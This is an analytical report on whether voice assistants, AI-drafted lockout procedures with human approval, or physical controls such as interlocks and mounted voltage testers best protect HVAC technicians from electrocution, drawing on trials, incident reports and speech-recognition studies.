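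In November 2025 Lawrence told Keating it was "too early to provide metrics". A field pilot with hand-picked technicians was still to come, so the 3,600 are potential users of Mark, and presumably far fewer had used it. Neither company appears to have published field results since. McPadden advises other firms to measure accuracy, time to resolution, first-time fixes, and technicians' confidence and mental load. Neither she nor Keating mentions lockout, voltage tests or injuries.

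Comfort next plans to add decades of service history, and Aquant's system also learns from technicians' conversations and how the jobs turned out. This could bring back the opinions Lawrence wanted to keep out. A service record usually shows whether the machine ran afterwards. If a technician skipped the second lockout and the unit ran, the job would look like a success, and software that learned from it might pick up the shortcut along with the repair.

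### Other deployments

The figures from other deployments are vendors' own claims, and they measure speed, cost or repair success. *AI in the Field* (2026), from the facilities company Vixxo, claims that technicians finish jobs 10–15% faster with AI support that includes its voice assistant. It advises customers to compare repeat visits, completion rates and labour hours with a control group, but does not list injuries. Aquant's *Comfort Systems* claims a 9% increase in the first-time fix rate and a 49% cut in resolution costs at the same contractor. Those gains came from a different product, Triage, so they can't count as results for Mark.

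Fewer repeat visits could make the work safer, since a technician who fixes the fault the first time doesn't have to open the cabinet again. None of these vendors reports measuring whether this happens. Calling out six voltages also takes time, so a vendor that promises shorter jobs has a reason to drop that step, which could make the work less safe.

Tradespeople are taking up AI. Occupational Health & Safety's *Skilled Trade Workers Turn to AI Amid Surge in Labor Demand* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 300 of them at NFPA's conference in June. In the survey, 39% chose AI and automation tools when asked which technologies had most affected their daily tasks. That category is much wider than voice guidance, and conference attendees may be keener on new tools than most tradespeople.

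### Experiments with guided physical tasks

Controlled experiments offer better evidence than vendors do, though the tasks tested are very different from work on a 480-volt cabinet. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) had 12 university students make tea, prepare two kinds of snack and apply a tourniquet. They did each task three times, in varying order: with only a brief description of the goal, with paper instructions, and with an assistant that guided them by speech and through an augmented-reality (AR) headset, which overlays information on the wearer's view.

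In *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026), 20 people arranged tangram tiles into target shapes under an overhead camera. In some rounds, software predicted where a hand was taking a tile and gave a warning before the tile landed in the wrong part of the shape. In other rounds, the warning came afterwards or not at all. *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (Eversberg and Lambrecht, 2023) studied ten experienced metalworkers doing a familiar job, repairing turbine blades.

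| Experiment | Guidance | Errors | Task success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellos and colleagues, first attempts | Goal only | 39% of steps | 20% | 106 s |
| | Paper | 18% of steps | 29% | 144 s |
| | Speech and AR | 16% of steps | 70% | 187 s |
| Mokhtar and colleagues | None | 4.9 per round | 45% | 194 s |
| | Warning after the mistake | 1.95 per round | 50% | 173 s |
| | Warning before the mistake | 0.9 per round | 70% | 149 s |
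| Eversberg and Lambrecht | AR compared with paper | Not compared | Not compared | 21% shorter |

The students succeeded far more often with the assistant than with paper, but they made errors in nearly the same share of steps, so most of the fall in errors came from having instructions of any kind. The assistant was also the slowest method, though the extra time would be justified if it made isolation safer. Students who used it first later succeeded in 67% of their unassisted attempts. They seem to have learned something, although they had also practised the task by then. With 12 participants, different results in a few attempts could change these percentages a lot.

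The tangram experiment comes closest to supporting the safety argument, because the software prevented mistakes, using a camera and a complete definition of a correct shape. When Mokhtar and colleagues ran it on recorded sessions, it anticipated 77% of the mistakes, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. People arranging tiles may tolerate false alarms, but a technician who keeps hearing them may take the headset off. The students' headset also had a camera, and its software could detect a step done out of order, but a voice-only assistant cannot see the work.

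The metalworkers, who most resemble HVAC technicians, reported a 26% lower workload with AR, and all ten preferred it to paper. But Eversberg and Lambrecht compared time, workload and ease of use, so their study can't show whether anyone forgot fewer steps with AR.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with novices in a laboratory, gave a more mixed result. It found no significant difference in completion time or number of attempts between people with and without access to language models. The assisted group got further, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Newer models might do better. But getting further without finishing is of little value in lockout, since someone who misses one step may still touch a live wire.

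### Spoken checklists in surgery

Hospitals have tried spoken checks on a much larger scale. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's checklist confirm items such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud at three set points. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared eight hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

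Urbach and colleagues (2014) could not reproduce this result in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, which covered 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Leape (2014) argued in the editorial *The Checklist Conundrum* that the surgical teams had probably not actually used the checklist, even though their hospitals reported high compliance. A technician could likewise say "done" to a voice assistant without completing the step, and the log would still show full compliance.

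Checklists seem to prevent omissions when people use them. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013), 17 operating-room teams worked through simulated emergencies. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

However, fewer omissions don't always mean less harm. Semrau and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India*, randomly assigned 120 birth facilities to a checklist with coaching or to their usual care. After two months, birth attendants in the checklist group carried out 73% of the recommended practices that observers looked for, compared with 42% in the usual-care group. Yet the rate of death or severe complications was almost the same in the two groups, at 15.1% and 15.3%.

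Checklists may suit electrical work better than childbirth. Much of what determines whether a mother or baby survives is beyond the attendant's control, whereas a proper voltage test would probably have revealed the live wires in both Kentucky deaths. If an assistant got technicians to do that test more often, injuries should fall.

### Measuring omitted steps

Supporters of voice guidance would need to show that guided technicians omit fewer isolation steps or suffer fewer injuries. Faster repairs would not be evidence of safety, because a technician can also save time by skipping the voltage test.

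Deaths are too rare, even among Comfort's 3,600 technicians, to show whether guidance helps, but skipped steps are much easier to count. If technicians fail to prove the tester again on 20% of jobs and guidance halves that rate, a comparison of about 200 jobs with guidance and 200 without would have a good chance of detecting the difference. Contractors could run the comparison on a training unit with a mislabelled switch, much as Arriaga's team used simulated emergencies, and also check whether technicians lock the unit out again after a test run.

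The comparison group should have a printed card with the same steps, because the students made nearly as few errors with paper as with the assistant. The contractor should also repeat the test some months later. In the Indian trial, the share of practices that attendants carried out fell from 73% to 62% by the twelfth month, after the coaching ended. Technicians may likewise stop listening to a voice that repeats the same instructions on every job.

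## The case for letting AI draft and a person approve

Voice guidance gives advice during the work, when the technician has little time to question it. Supporters of draft and approve would have AI do its part earlier, and they argue as follows:

1. AI can find and arrange documents much faster than a person can.
2. It does not know the site and cannot bear responsibility for the result.
3. A competent person knows the site and can bear responsibility.
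4. AI should therefore prepare the procedure or recommendation, and the person should decide whether to use it.

AI seems to speed up drafting. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes engineers using a language model to help turn the specifications for European rail signalling data into a catalogue of 147 rules. The model saved effort. Some of its output looked right but was wrong. For example, it confused positions measured along one stretch of track with positions on the whole network. Checking software or a human reviewer caught these errors.

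Toth, Nemeth and colleagues show in *AI-Augmented Systems for Enhancing Safety and Efficiency in Live Working* why the reviewer has to know the trade. They asked a model how to replace an insulator on a live 69,000-volt line, then trained it on technical papers and asked again. Engineers who train live-line workers preferred the second answer, but both answers contained invented technical points and listed the steps only "almost correctly", which isn't good enough for work on a live line. Toth and colleagues concluded that only a user with expertise can guard against such errors, though a single question is thin evidence.

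The third premise is weaker than it looks, because an electrician who has never been on a particular roof has only general knowledge of rooftop units, which is roughly what the model can provide. The argument also assumes that the approver will notice a bad draft. Michigan Tech's *Proceed with Caution* (2026), a set of slides on AI in safety documents, warns that understaffed reviewers tend to "edit for style" instead of checking the steps.

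### Three arrangements that share the name

"Draft and approve" can mean that AI writes a lockout procedure for a particular machine and a qualified person checks it against the machine before releasing it. It can also mean that a supervisor approves a plan for the day's job before the technician leaves. Some people also use the term when a voice assistant proposes a step and the technician says yes before doing it. The chance of catching an error differs greatly among these three cases. The times below are rough estimates.

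| | Lockout procedure | Job plan | Spoken step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A qualified person who has inspected the unit | A supervisor | The technician doing the work |
| Time to decide | Hours or days | Minutes | Seconds |
| Information | The whole draft, the manual, the drawings and the unit | The whole plan, the customer's description and past service records | The unit, but only one step of the procedure |
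| Independence | High, if the approver isn't waiting for the repair | Moderate, since the supervisor also has a schedule to keep | None |

A job plan covers more than isolation. According to EC&M's *NFPA 70E*, it sets out the main steps, the electrical hazards of each task, any shock and arc flash assessments, and the procedures and precautions to use. It is also the basis for the briefing before work starts. Telecom & Utility Construction (2026) reports on AI-supported tools for job hazard assessments in the fleet operation of Entergy, a US utility. McDonald, who presented the work, said paper forms require so much writing that they often limit discussion of the risks.

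If AI wrote the plan, the crew could spend more time talking. EHS Today's *The Importance of Conducting Comprehensive Hazard Assessments for Safe Electrical Work* recommends involving everyone who touches the job, because each person notices different hazards. That benefit disappears if a supervisor approves the plan alone at a desk. The supervisor might still notice that the plan sends one person to take live readings on a roof, but is unlikely to know about a supply that is missing from the records.

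The technician on the roof has the best view of the equipment but hears only one step at a time, which makes omissions hard to notice. If the assistant goes straight from locking the switch to disconnecting the motor, both instructions sound reasonable, and the technician may not realize that itskipped discharging the capacitor. Some technicians may also ask for help because they don't know what to do next, and they lack the competence that the argument assumes the approver has.

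### A rooftop unit with two electrical supplies

Approval is most likely to work when the AI drafts a written lockout procedure. Suppose a contractor wants one for the rooftop unit with the failed fan motor, and the unit also has a service outlet for technicians' tools. *Convenience Outlets*, a section of Carrier's manual for its 48HC rooftop units, describes one type of outlet powered by the unit and another powered separately. This unit has the second type, and an electrician ran a separate 120-volt circuit to it.

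Carrier warns that units with these outlets may have more than one disconnect. *Through-the-door Disconnect*, from another equipment manual, gives a similar warning. But a manufacturer cannot know where an installer put the second disconnect, so even a model given the whole manual could not locate it.

The contractor gives the model the manual's chapter on the fan and a sample form to follow. One such form, Illinois Wesleyan University's *Energy Source Evaluation and Energy Control Procedure*, has spaces for each energy source, the means and location of isolation, and the steps for shutting down, locking, releasing stored energy and verifying. The university filled it in for single-source equipment in all its buildings and gave the location of the main disconnect as "always near equipment". A model that copied this form could carry both assumptions over to a unit that has more than one energy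 source and a disconnect elsewhere.

Here is the model's draft, with the version that the approver eventually signs:

| | Version 1, drafted by AI | Version 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical supplies | 480 V, three-phase | 480 V, three-phase, **and 120 V to the service outlet** |
| Isolation | Disconnect switch beside the unit | Disconnect switch beside the unit **and breaker 14 in the lighting panel on the floor below** |
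| Locks | One | **Two, one at each location** |
| Stored energy | Secure the fan; discharge the capacitor | Same |
| Voltage test | Six readings on the supply side of the contactor | The same six, **plus readings at the outlet's incoming terminals** |

Version 1 would be correct for a unit without an outlet, and nothing in it looks wrong. A technician could follow it exactly, get six accurate readings of zero, all on the 480-volt supply, and still touch a live 120-volt wire elsewhere in the cabinet.

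The approver is a qualified electrician who did not ask for the draft. Before reading it, they list the unit's energy sources from the building's electrical drawings, so that the draft doesn't influence the list. The drawings show two electrical supplies to the unit, one from a 480-volt panel and one from breaker 12 in the lighting panel. The approver then opens version 1 of the draft, which includes only one electrical supply.

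On the roof, the approver finds the outlet with its own conduit and measures 120 volts. A colleague downstairs switches off breaker 12, but the reading does not change. It drops to zero when the colleague switches off breaker 14. The drawing correctly showed a second circuit but had the wrong breaker number, so an approver who relied on the drawing alone would have signed a procedure for locking out the wrong breaker.

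The approver also has to decide where to test. The outlet has ground-fault protection, which cuts power to its sockets when it detects current leaking to ground. If the protection has tripped, a tester plugged into a socket will read zero even though the wires behind it are still live. Version 2 therefore calls for readings at the incoming terminals.

Carrier's warning tells technicians to lock and tag the second switch "if necessary", and a model might copy those words too. OSHA (2000) is stricter. If a switch can be locked, an employer may use a tag instead only if it can show that its tagout program fully protects workers. Version 2 requires a lock in both places.

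The approver signs version 2 with the date, the unit's serial number and a list of what they checked: the manual, the drawings, the unit and both isolation points. Without that list, the signature would show only that someone had accepted the document. The version record keeps the original draft, the documents the model used and the reason for each change. The contractor withdraws version 1 from phones, binders and any assistant's document collection, because a technician might otherwise still get it in answer to a question.

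Even version 2 will go out of date. ISHN's *Why Your Lockout Procedures Stop Matching Reality Within 12 Months* says the annual inspection should be "a genuine field verification, not a desk review", in which the inspector compares each energy source and isolation point with the machine. It gives a replaced motor as an example of a change that nobody enters in the procedure. The technician who fits the new fan motor should therefore report anything that no longer matches the procedure.

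A contractor with a dozen similar units on one roof may want one procedure for all of them. Rockwell Automation's *Lockout Tagout Procedures* advises grouping only simple machines that have the same types of energy source and methods of isolation. Someone therefore has to find out which of the twelve units have outlets and how each outlet gets its power.

### The evidence from HVAC, and a stricter rule

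A systematic review from September shows how little field evidence supports any of these arrangements. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, examined 66 peer-reviewed studies. Only four had pilot-level evidence, meaning a short trial in a real building with measured results, and two described the same trial. The reviewers rated none of the studies ready for industry now, three near-term and 63 research-only.

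The three near-term papers cover only two systems, neither of which guided a repair. One adjusted heating and cooling in a real office over about seven and a half weeks, and the other extracted information from building documents. Members of the review team disclosed that they had co-authored the paper on the document system. Nine studies dealt mainly with finding and diagnosing faults, the work closest to a technician's, but none included a live trial.

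One person made all the review's ratings, and the search stopped at the end of March 2026 and left out preprints and vendor demonstrations. Its verdict of "none ready now" therefore describes the published evidence and cannot show that every product on sale is unsafe. Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models, but Neubauer and colleagues would not accept a more capable model as a substitute for field testing.

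The review recommends a minimum package for any use of language models in HVAC operations. The second column below applies this package to lockout drafting, which the review does not discuss.

| Minimum requirement | What it could mean for lockout drafts |
|---|---|
| Answers grounded in trusted documents or data | The model works from the unit's manual, the building's drawings and current approved procedures |
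| Human review before anyone acts on safety-related output | A qualified person inspects the unit and signs |
| Safety limits fixed outside the language model | Ordinary software blocks any procedure that has no discharge step or voltage test |
| A fallback that works without the model | Technicians have a copy of the approved procedure and someone to call |
| Logs of prompts, sources, outputs and human overrides | The contractor keeps version 1 and the reasons for changing it |
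| Testing on the actual task with real building data | The contractor tries the system on units whose supplies it has already traced, including some with two |

A fixed software check could reject a draft with no voltage test, but it would have passed version 1, which had every section filled in. The rail engineers could use a mathematical solver to test data against formal rules, but a solver cannot work out that an installer added a circuit nobody documented.

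The general argument for draft and approve allows AI to write a new procedure as long as a competent person approves it. Neubauer and colleagues propose a stricter rule for technician support. They would let a model turn manuals, alarm logs and past work orders into step-by-step help, but only to retrieve and explain trusted procedures. It should "not generate new maintenance actions". Under this rule, the model could find version 2 and explain why it needs two locks, but a person would have to write the procedure.

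The review is less strict about building energy models, the computer simulations that engineers use to plan retrofits. It accepts AI drafts of these models if an engineer reviews them before use, and it notes that engineers can catch errors before they have consequences. The same reasoning could justify AI drafts of lockout procedures, because a mistake on paper hurts nobody until a technician acts on it, but not new steps spoken to a technician who is already working inside the cabinet.

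The stricter rule is also hard on small contractors. If a firm has no written procedures, the only trusted documents the model can retrieve are manufacturers' manuals, which won't show where the building's breakers are. Such a firm would gain the most from drafting help, but it may have nobody free to check the drafts.

*Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) describes a middle course for factory assembly, in which the model writes each instruction from structured product data and may not add safety advice beyond the warnings already attached to that step. This prevents it from inventing precautions, but if an engineer forgot to attach an isolation warning, the instruction would omit it too. The paper treats such an omission as an engineering defect and makes human approval part of the system's design.

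### How Exelon's engineers check answers

A system at the US utility company Exelon comes close to following the stricter rule. *ELECTRA*, by Warren, Mandati and colleagues, describes a tool that four of Exelon's operating companies use to search their standards for electricity distribution. One company's standards can run to more than 7,500 pages, and an engineer typically took 10 to 30 minutes to find a single requirement. The tool finds the relevant passages and answers by quoting them, with the document name and page number.

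The engineer reviews an answer by opening the cited page and comparing it with the quotation. An earlier version paraphrased the standards, so engineers had to search for the source themselves. Warren and colleagues estimate that checking now takes less than a minute. They describe no second reviewer or formal sign-off, so the engineer who asks the question also checks the answer, though at a desk with the source open.

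They tested both versions on 932 questions with expert-verified answers and used another language model to score the results out of five. The score for how well the sources supported the answers rose from 3.46 to 4.73, but the score for similarity to the verified answers rose only from 2.80 to 3.11.

Some of the larger gain also reflects the format. In one example, both versions correctly stated that a cabinet door needed a hasp with a 7/16-inch hole, but the paraphrase scored 3 and the quotation scored 5. The similarity score may instead underrate quotations, since a correct quotation can be worded very differently from an expert's summary.

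ELECTRA also shows engineers a quality score for each answer, and phrases such as "cannot find" lower it. That could be a bad incentive in a lockout tool. For the rooftop unit, the most useful draft might have included the words "cannot find where the outlet gets its power", so the approver would have known exactly what to look for.

Page references help an approver quickly check what the draft contains, but they don't help the approver find what it leaves out. ELECTRA reduces this problem by also retrieving up to four pages on either side of each passage it finds. For the rooftop unit, that might have retrieved Carrier's warning if the warning was close to the chapter on the fan, but it would not have found breaker 14.

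### Does approval use up the time saved?

Critics object that checking an AI draft properly could take as long as writing the procedure. The published figures do little to settle this. According to Michigan Tech's slides, AI cuts the time needed to compile hazards from 5–10 days to one, but the slides give no source and don't list review by a competent person among the stages. Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, had ChatGPT draft risk analyses for four types of machinery, including motorised gates and printing presses. After expert feedback, all four agreed with the reference analyses. The method was rated 4.95 out of 5 for time efficiency, but that rating does not measure hours saved.

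As a rough calculation for the rooftop unit, suppose that without AI someone spends an hour gathering documents, an hour writing, and an hour and a half inspecting the unit and tracing its circuits. With AI, preparing the draft takes 10 minutes and reading and correcting it takes 20. The inspection still takes an hour and a half. The total falls from 210 minutes to 120, a saving of 43%.

Someone has to inspect the unit whether or not AI wrote the draft, so requiring approval reduces the saving but doesn't eliminate it. Even if drafting and reading took no time, the contractor would save only 57%. A vendor that promised 90% would have to cut the inspection. The contractor can also reuse the approved procedure on later visits, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

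The objection is stronger for job plans. Spending five minutes on each of 30 plans would take a supervisor two and a half hours every morning, so the supervisor would probably start approving them at a glance. It would make more sense to reserve careful review for jobs that involve live testing, variable-speed drives or unfamiliar equipment.

The objection is mostly right about spoken steps. A technician's approval adds no protection unless they check each step in the manual, and doing that loses the convenience of having an assistant.

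The draft-and-approve method is also hard to use on emergency calls. On a contractor's first visit to a building, the unit may have no approved procedure, and the customer won't want to wait a day for one. Nobody will have traced the unit's supplies before the technician arrives. An AI draft could still list places to look for a second supply, such as a service outlet or an extra conduit, but the technician would have to find the switches and test the wires.

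## The case for physical controls over spoken checks

On an emergency call with no approved procedure, a technician has to rely on their own care and whatever protective devices the equipment has. Advocates of physical controls want the devices to provide as much of the protection as possible, because an interlock works as well on the tenth call of the day as on the first. They can accept that an assistant will usually recommend the right step, but they object that a recommendation doesn't disconnect the power.

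### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists rank protective measures using the five levels in the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the fan motor job.

| Level | What it does | On the fan motor job |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Opening the disconnect, so there is no mains voltage to touch |
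| Substitution | Replaces the hazard with a smaller one | Checking the windings with the power off instead of taking live readings |
| Engineering controls | Keep the hazard away from people | Door interlock, bleed resistor, ground-fault protection |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Written procedure, training, warning label, voice prompt |
| Personal protective equipment | Protects the worker's body | Insulating gloves, arc-rated clothing |

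According to NIOSH, the top three levels of the hierarchy of controls (elimination, substitution and engineering controls) are more effective because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". A voice prompt works only if the technician hears it, understands it, believes it and acts on it, so it belongs in the same category as a warning label, even though a voice assistant can also answer questions.

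Lockout is both an administrative and a physical control. Someone has to follow the rule to fit the lock, but once it is on, it holds the switch open whether or not anyone remembers it. The voltage test also relies on a person choosing to do it. Advocates of physical controls therefore still need administrative controls, and their claim is about which safeguard should come last.

The ranking is a rule of thumb about general effectiveness, not a result of trials on rooftop units. A badly installed interlock can be worse than a good checklist because people trust the interlock. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* advises employers to choose the controls that are most feasible, effective and permanent, but many controls aren't feasible for a contractor who visits a unit once a year and doesn't own it.

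### Two checks that fail together

Two safeguards are independent if the mistake that defeats one leaves the other working. Spoken checks are often not independent of the instructions they check. On the rooftop unit with two supplies, the building's drawing showed breaker 12 feeding the service outlet, but the outlet was actually fed by breaker 14. An assistant working from that drawing would tell the technician to switch off breaker 12, then ask whether it was off. The technician would truthfully answer yes. The outlet would still be live, even though the log contained an instruction, a check and a confirmation.

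Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant names the wrong breaker on one job in 100. An independent check that misses one in ten of these errors would reduce the rate of dangerous jobs to one in 1,000. A spoken question about the breaker the assistant named would catch none of them, however often it was repeated, so the rate would stay at one in 100.

A measurement at the outlet's terminals doesn't depend on which breaker anyone named. But the assistant can still undermine the check if it also chooses where to test. The faulty AI draft for that unit called for readings only on the 480-volt supply. A check is independent only if someone or something other than the assistant determines what to test, such as the technician tracing every conduit that enters the cabinet.

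The federal rule follows the same logic. In a 2012 letter, OSHA explained that employers generally may not test a circuit at a point away from the parts a worker will touch. The restriction protects someone who has switched off the wrong circuit, or switched off the right one and then opened the wrong cabinet.

### Locks, interlocks and resistors

Each person on a job fits their own lock, so a colleague who finishes early can't restore the power while someone else is still inside, but this relies on each person deciding to fit their lock.

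Door interlocks take away the technician's choice of whether to switch off the equipment before opening the cabinet. Some are mechanical and keep the cabinet shut while the disconnect handle is on. Others are small switches that cut the control power when the door opens, so the contactor releases and the motor stops. The electrical kind is weaker because a contactor with welded contacts will stay closed whatever the door switch does. With either kind, the terminals on the supply side of the disconnect remain live.

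NIOSH says the best engineering controls are part of the original design, act at the source and need little from the user. Bleed resistors meet all these conditions, but they can fail without any sign. In the drive with a 2,000-microfarad bus, for example, two equal bleed resistors in parallel might bring 650 volts down to 50 in five minutes. If one burns open, the discharge takes twice as long. After five minutes the bus is still at about 180 volts and holds about 32 joules, more than 30 times the NFPA 70E threshold for that voltage. A technician who waited the full time on the label would have no reason to suspect this without a meter.

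A ground-fault device compares the current going out to the equipment with the current coming back. It cuts the power if some is missing, because the missing current may be flowing through a person. The type that protects people trips at about 5 milliamperes, well below the 100 milliamperes that can cause fibrillation. It does not protect someone who touches two live conductors while insulated from ground, because all the current still comes back.

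### Permanently mounted testers

A permanently mounted absence-of-voltage tester performs the test itself. An installer wires its leads to the conductors inside the cabinet and fits a button and lights on the door, so the technician can test before opening the cabinet. SMC Electric's *Prior to NFPA 70E 2018* (2018) explains that NFPA 70E first allowed such a device as an alternative to a handheld instrument in its 2018 edition.

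When the technician presses the button, a typical tester first checks its own circuit against a known internal voltage. It then confirms that each lead still touches its conductor, looks for voltage, and repeats the checks on itself before it lights a green lamp. The check on the leads is the main advantage over an ordinary indicator light, which goes out when one of its wires comes off and so looks the same as it would on a dead circuit. The tester's green lamp stays dark if a lead comes off, so the technician has to get out a meter.

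The green lamp applies only to the conductors that the installer connected to the tester. On the unit with two supplies, a tester on the 480-volt side could show green while the outlet is still live. A tester on a drive's incoming AC terminals can also show green while the DC bus is still at several hundred volts, because the rectifier at the drive's input lets current into the bus but not back out. The tester also doesn't detect refrigerant pressure or a fan turning in the wind.

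Panduit's *NFPA 70e Technical Committee* (2026) sets out the standard's conditions. The tester must be permanently mounted according to the manufacturer's instructions and certified to the product standard UL 1436. It must also take the same readings a technician would take with a handheld tester, and check that it is working before and after taking them.

Panduit sells these testers. Rockwell Automation argues for an alternative, in which the technician pushes a portable meter's probes into test points on the cabinet door. It quotes a committee statement from the 2021 revision cycle that such devices need no exception in the standard. Panduit quotes August 2025 minutes in which the committee said that permanently mounted devices used with a portable instrument must meet the same conditions as a mounted tester. The later statement supports Panduit's position, but each company interprets the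 standard in favour of its own products, so a contractor should check the wording of the 2027 edition.

Rockwell Automation also warns that mounted testers are "both dangerous and useless if installed incorrectly" or away from the point of work. The warning comes from a competitor, but it is correct. EC&M's *A Safer Approach to Verifying the Absence of Voltage* notes that workers using test points may not trust the reading at the door and may open the cabinet to look, which exposes them to the conductors they were trying to avoid.

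OSHA's position on mounted testers is less clear. In its 2012 letter, OSHA said it would accept indicator lights wired to a disconnect only as a redundant sign that the switch was open. Mounted testers do much more than those lights, and Panduit dates its first one to 2017, so OSHA can't have been considering them when it wrote the letter. However, its objection to testing at a remote point would still apply to a tester with its leads in the wrong place.

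### What "yes, it's off" establishes

A voice assistant asks whether the disconnect is off, and the log records the technician's answer, "yes, it's off". The technician is safe only if every condition in the first column below is true.

| What has to be true | How it can be false | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The technician said those words | The software dropped a "not", or picked up somebody else | Repeating the words back |
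| The technician believes it, and means the right thing | They answered from habit, or "it" was the fan | A question they can't answer without looking |
| The conductors are dead | Wrong switch, stuck pole, backfeed, charged capacitor | A measurement at the conductors |

Better speech recognition could make the first row nearly perfect without affecting the third. Both Kentucky deaths belong in the lower rows. If someone had asked the trainee whether the old lighting cable was dead, he might well have sincerely said yes.

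An assistant can get somewhat more reliable answers by asking for readings instead of a yes or no. "What did the tester read on the live source, before and after?" is harder to answer from habit than "Is it off?" If the technician answers "zero", either the tester is faulty or the technician misunderstood the step. But a technician in a hurry can still make up a plausible reading, such as 120 volts.

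### The Missouri technician and the ground wire

On 17 June 1994, a 33-year-old technician in Missouri was repairing an air conditioner outside a rented house. According to NIOSH's *Service Technician Electrocuted While Repairing Air Conditioning Unit*, he fixed a refrigerant leak, asked the tenants to turn the thermostat to cool, and went back to find out why the compressor wasn't running. He then took the cover off the electrical controls. The screw holding the cover also held the wire that grounded the unit's metal case, so removing the screw disconnected the ground. The manufacturer had specified a grounding point on the back of the starter box, but some installers found the cover screw more convenient.

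He was kneeling on moist earth and leaning against the case when the compressor shorted internally to the case. The ground wire was not in place, so the current went in through his left side and out through his knee. If the wire had been in place, a large current would have flowed through it and probably tripped the breaker. A utility worker who had come to disconnect the electricity to the house found him.

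Asking whether the unit was off would have achieved little, because the technician had just had it switched on. To warn him of the particular danger, an assistant would have needed these facts:

| Fact | Who could have known it | A question that might have brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| The unit was live as he removed the cover | The technician | "Have you opened the disconnect?" |
| The cover screw also held the ground wire | Anyone who looked closely at the screw | "Is there a wire under any screw you're removing?" |
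| The compressor had a short to the case, or was about to | Perhaps nobody without a test | "With the power off, what resistance do you read from each compressor terminal to the case?" |
| He was on wet ground and touching the case | The technician | "What are you kneeling on, and what are you touching?" |

An assistant would be least likely to ask the question about the screw. The manufacturer's manual shows the ground wire on the back of the starter box, so an assistant relying on it would have had no reason to treat the cover as important.

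The question about the disconnect would have been enough if he had acted on it, because opening the disconnect would have removed the danger in the other three rows even if nobody knew about them. He may not have needed the power on at that moment, since NIOSH believed he was getting ready to use a continuity tester, which is for dead circuits. An assistant that insisted he open the disconnect before the cover came off could have saved him. But he had been trained, and he wasn't kneeling on cardboard that day even though his employer provided it and enforced its use, so it is hard to be confident that he would have heeded one more reminder.

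Neither ground-fault protection nor a ground wire attached at the specified point would have required any action from him. A mechanic who died in July 1995 also lacked a working ground. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* reports that he had replaced two fuses in an air conditioner without opening its disconnect, and that the unit's ground wire had never been connected. A fault at the condenser fan motor made the frame live, and he touched a bracket on the motor.

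### What gets lost between the mouth and the text

Even the first row of the "yes, it's off" table can fail on a noisy site. The usual measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Audio benchmarks rarely cover industrial settings (*SCENEBench*, 2026), so the evidence comes from other settings.

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) compared eleven current speech recognition systems on recordings that included messages one person read with a fan running and audiobook sentences captured by a distant microphone while several people talked. *FFASR* (2026) simulated distant microphones at three noise levels. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) mixed noise and music into clear recordings to test two newer recognisers, and *The Talking Robot* (2026) did something similar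 with synthetic speech and Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser.

| Test | Conditions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mansoor and colleagues | Fan running, one reader | 2.5–11.4% of words |
| | Distant microphone, several people talking | 38.7–94.9% of words |
| *FFASR* | Distant microphone, low, medium and high noise | 10.1%, 20.5% and 41.3% of words on average |
| *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* | Noise as strong as the speech | About 5% of words |
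| | Noise about three times as strong | 12% and 19% of words |
| *The Talking Robot* | Noise as strong as the speech | 36% of characters |

With noise as strong as the speech, the error rate was about 5% in one test and 36% in another, though the second test counted character errors. A contractor therefore can't look up a single error rate for noisy sites. The rate depends heavily on the recogniser and the distance to the microphone. Steady noise also seems to interfere less than voices. *Oído* (2026) found that car noise added less than 0.3 points to the word error rate, while cafeteria noise added about five or six. *EBuddy* (2026) cites work showing that recognition can be reliable in noisy places even with technical vocabulary. Supporters of voice guidance are probably right that a good headset can deal with most of the noise.

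Average error rates give little indication of which words were wrong, though. One test sentence in *SITAR* (2026) loses only the word "not", which reverses its meaning but produces a word error rate of only 5.3%. *Voice Agents* (2026) notes that one wrong number can also change what a system does, even if every other word is right. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are hard to tell apart beside a noisy compressor, and they may refer to two different breakers.

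In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect notes written from transcripts. They added background noise to 272 simulated medical consultations, transcribed them, and had a language model write structured notes from the transcripts. Steady noise (they give HVAC hum as an example, though the recordings came from offices, a cafeteria and traffic) raised the word error rate by only 0.71 points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. In one case "I don't see that larger circular rash" lost its "don't", and in another a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs was recorded as managing three or four steps. The exact rates deserve some caution because a language model also scored the notes, but similar errors could easily occur when a technician speaks to an assistant on a roof.

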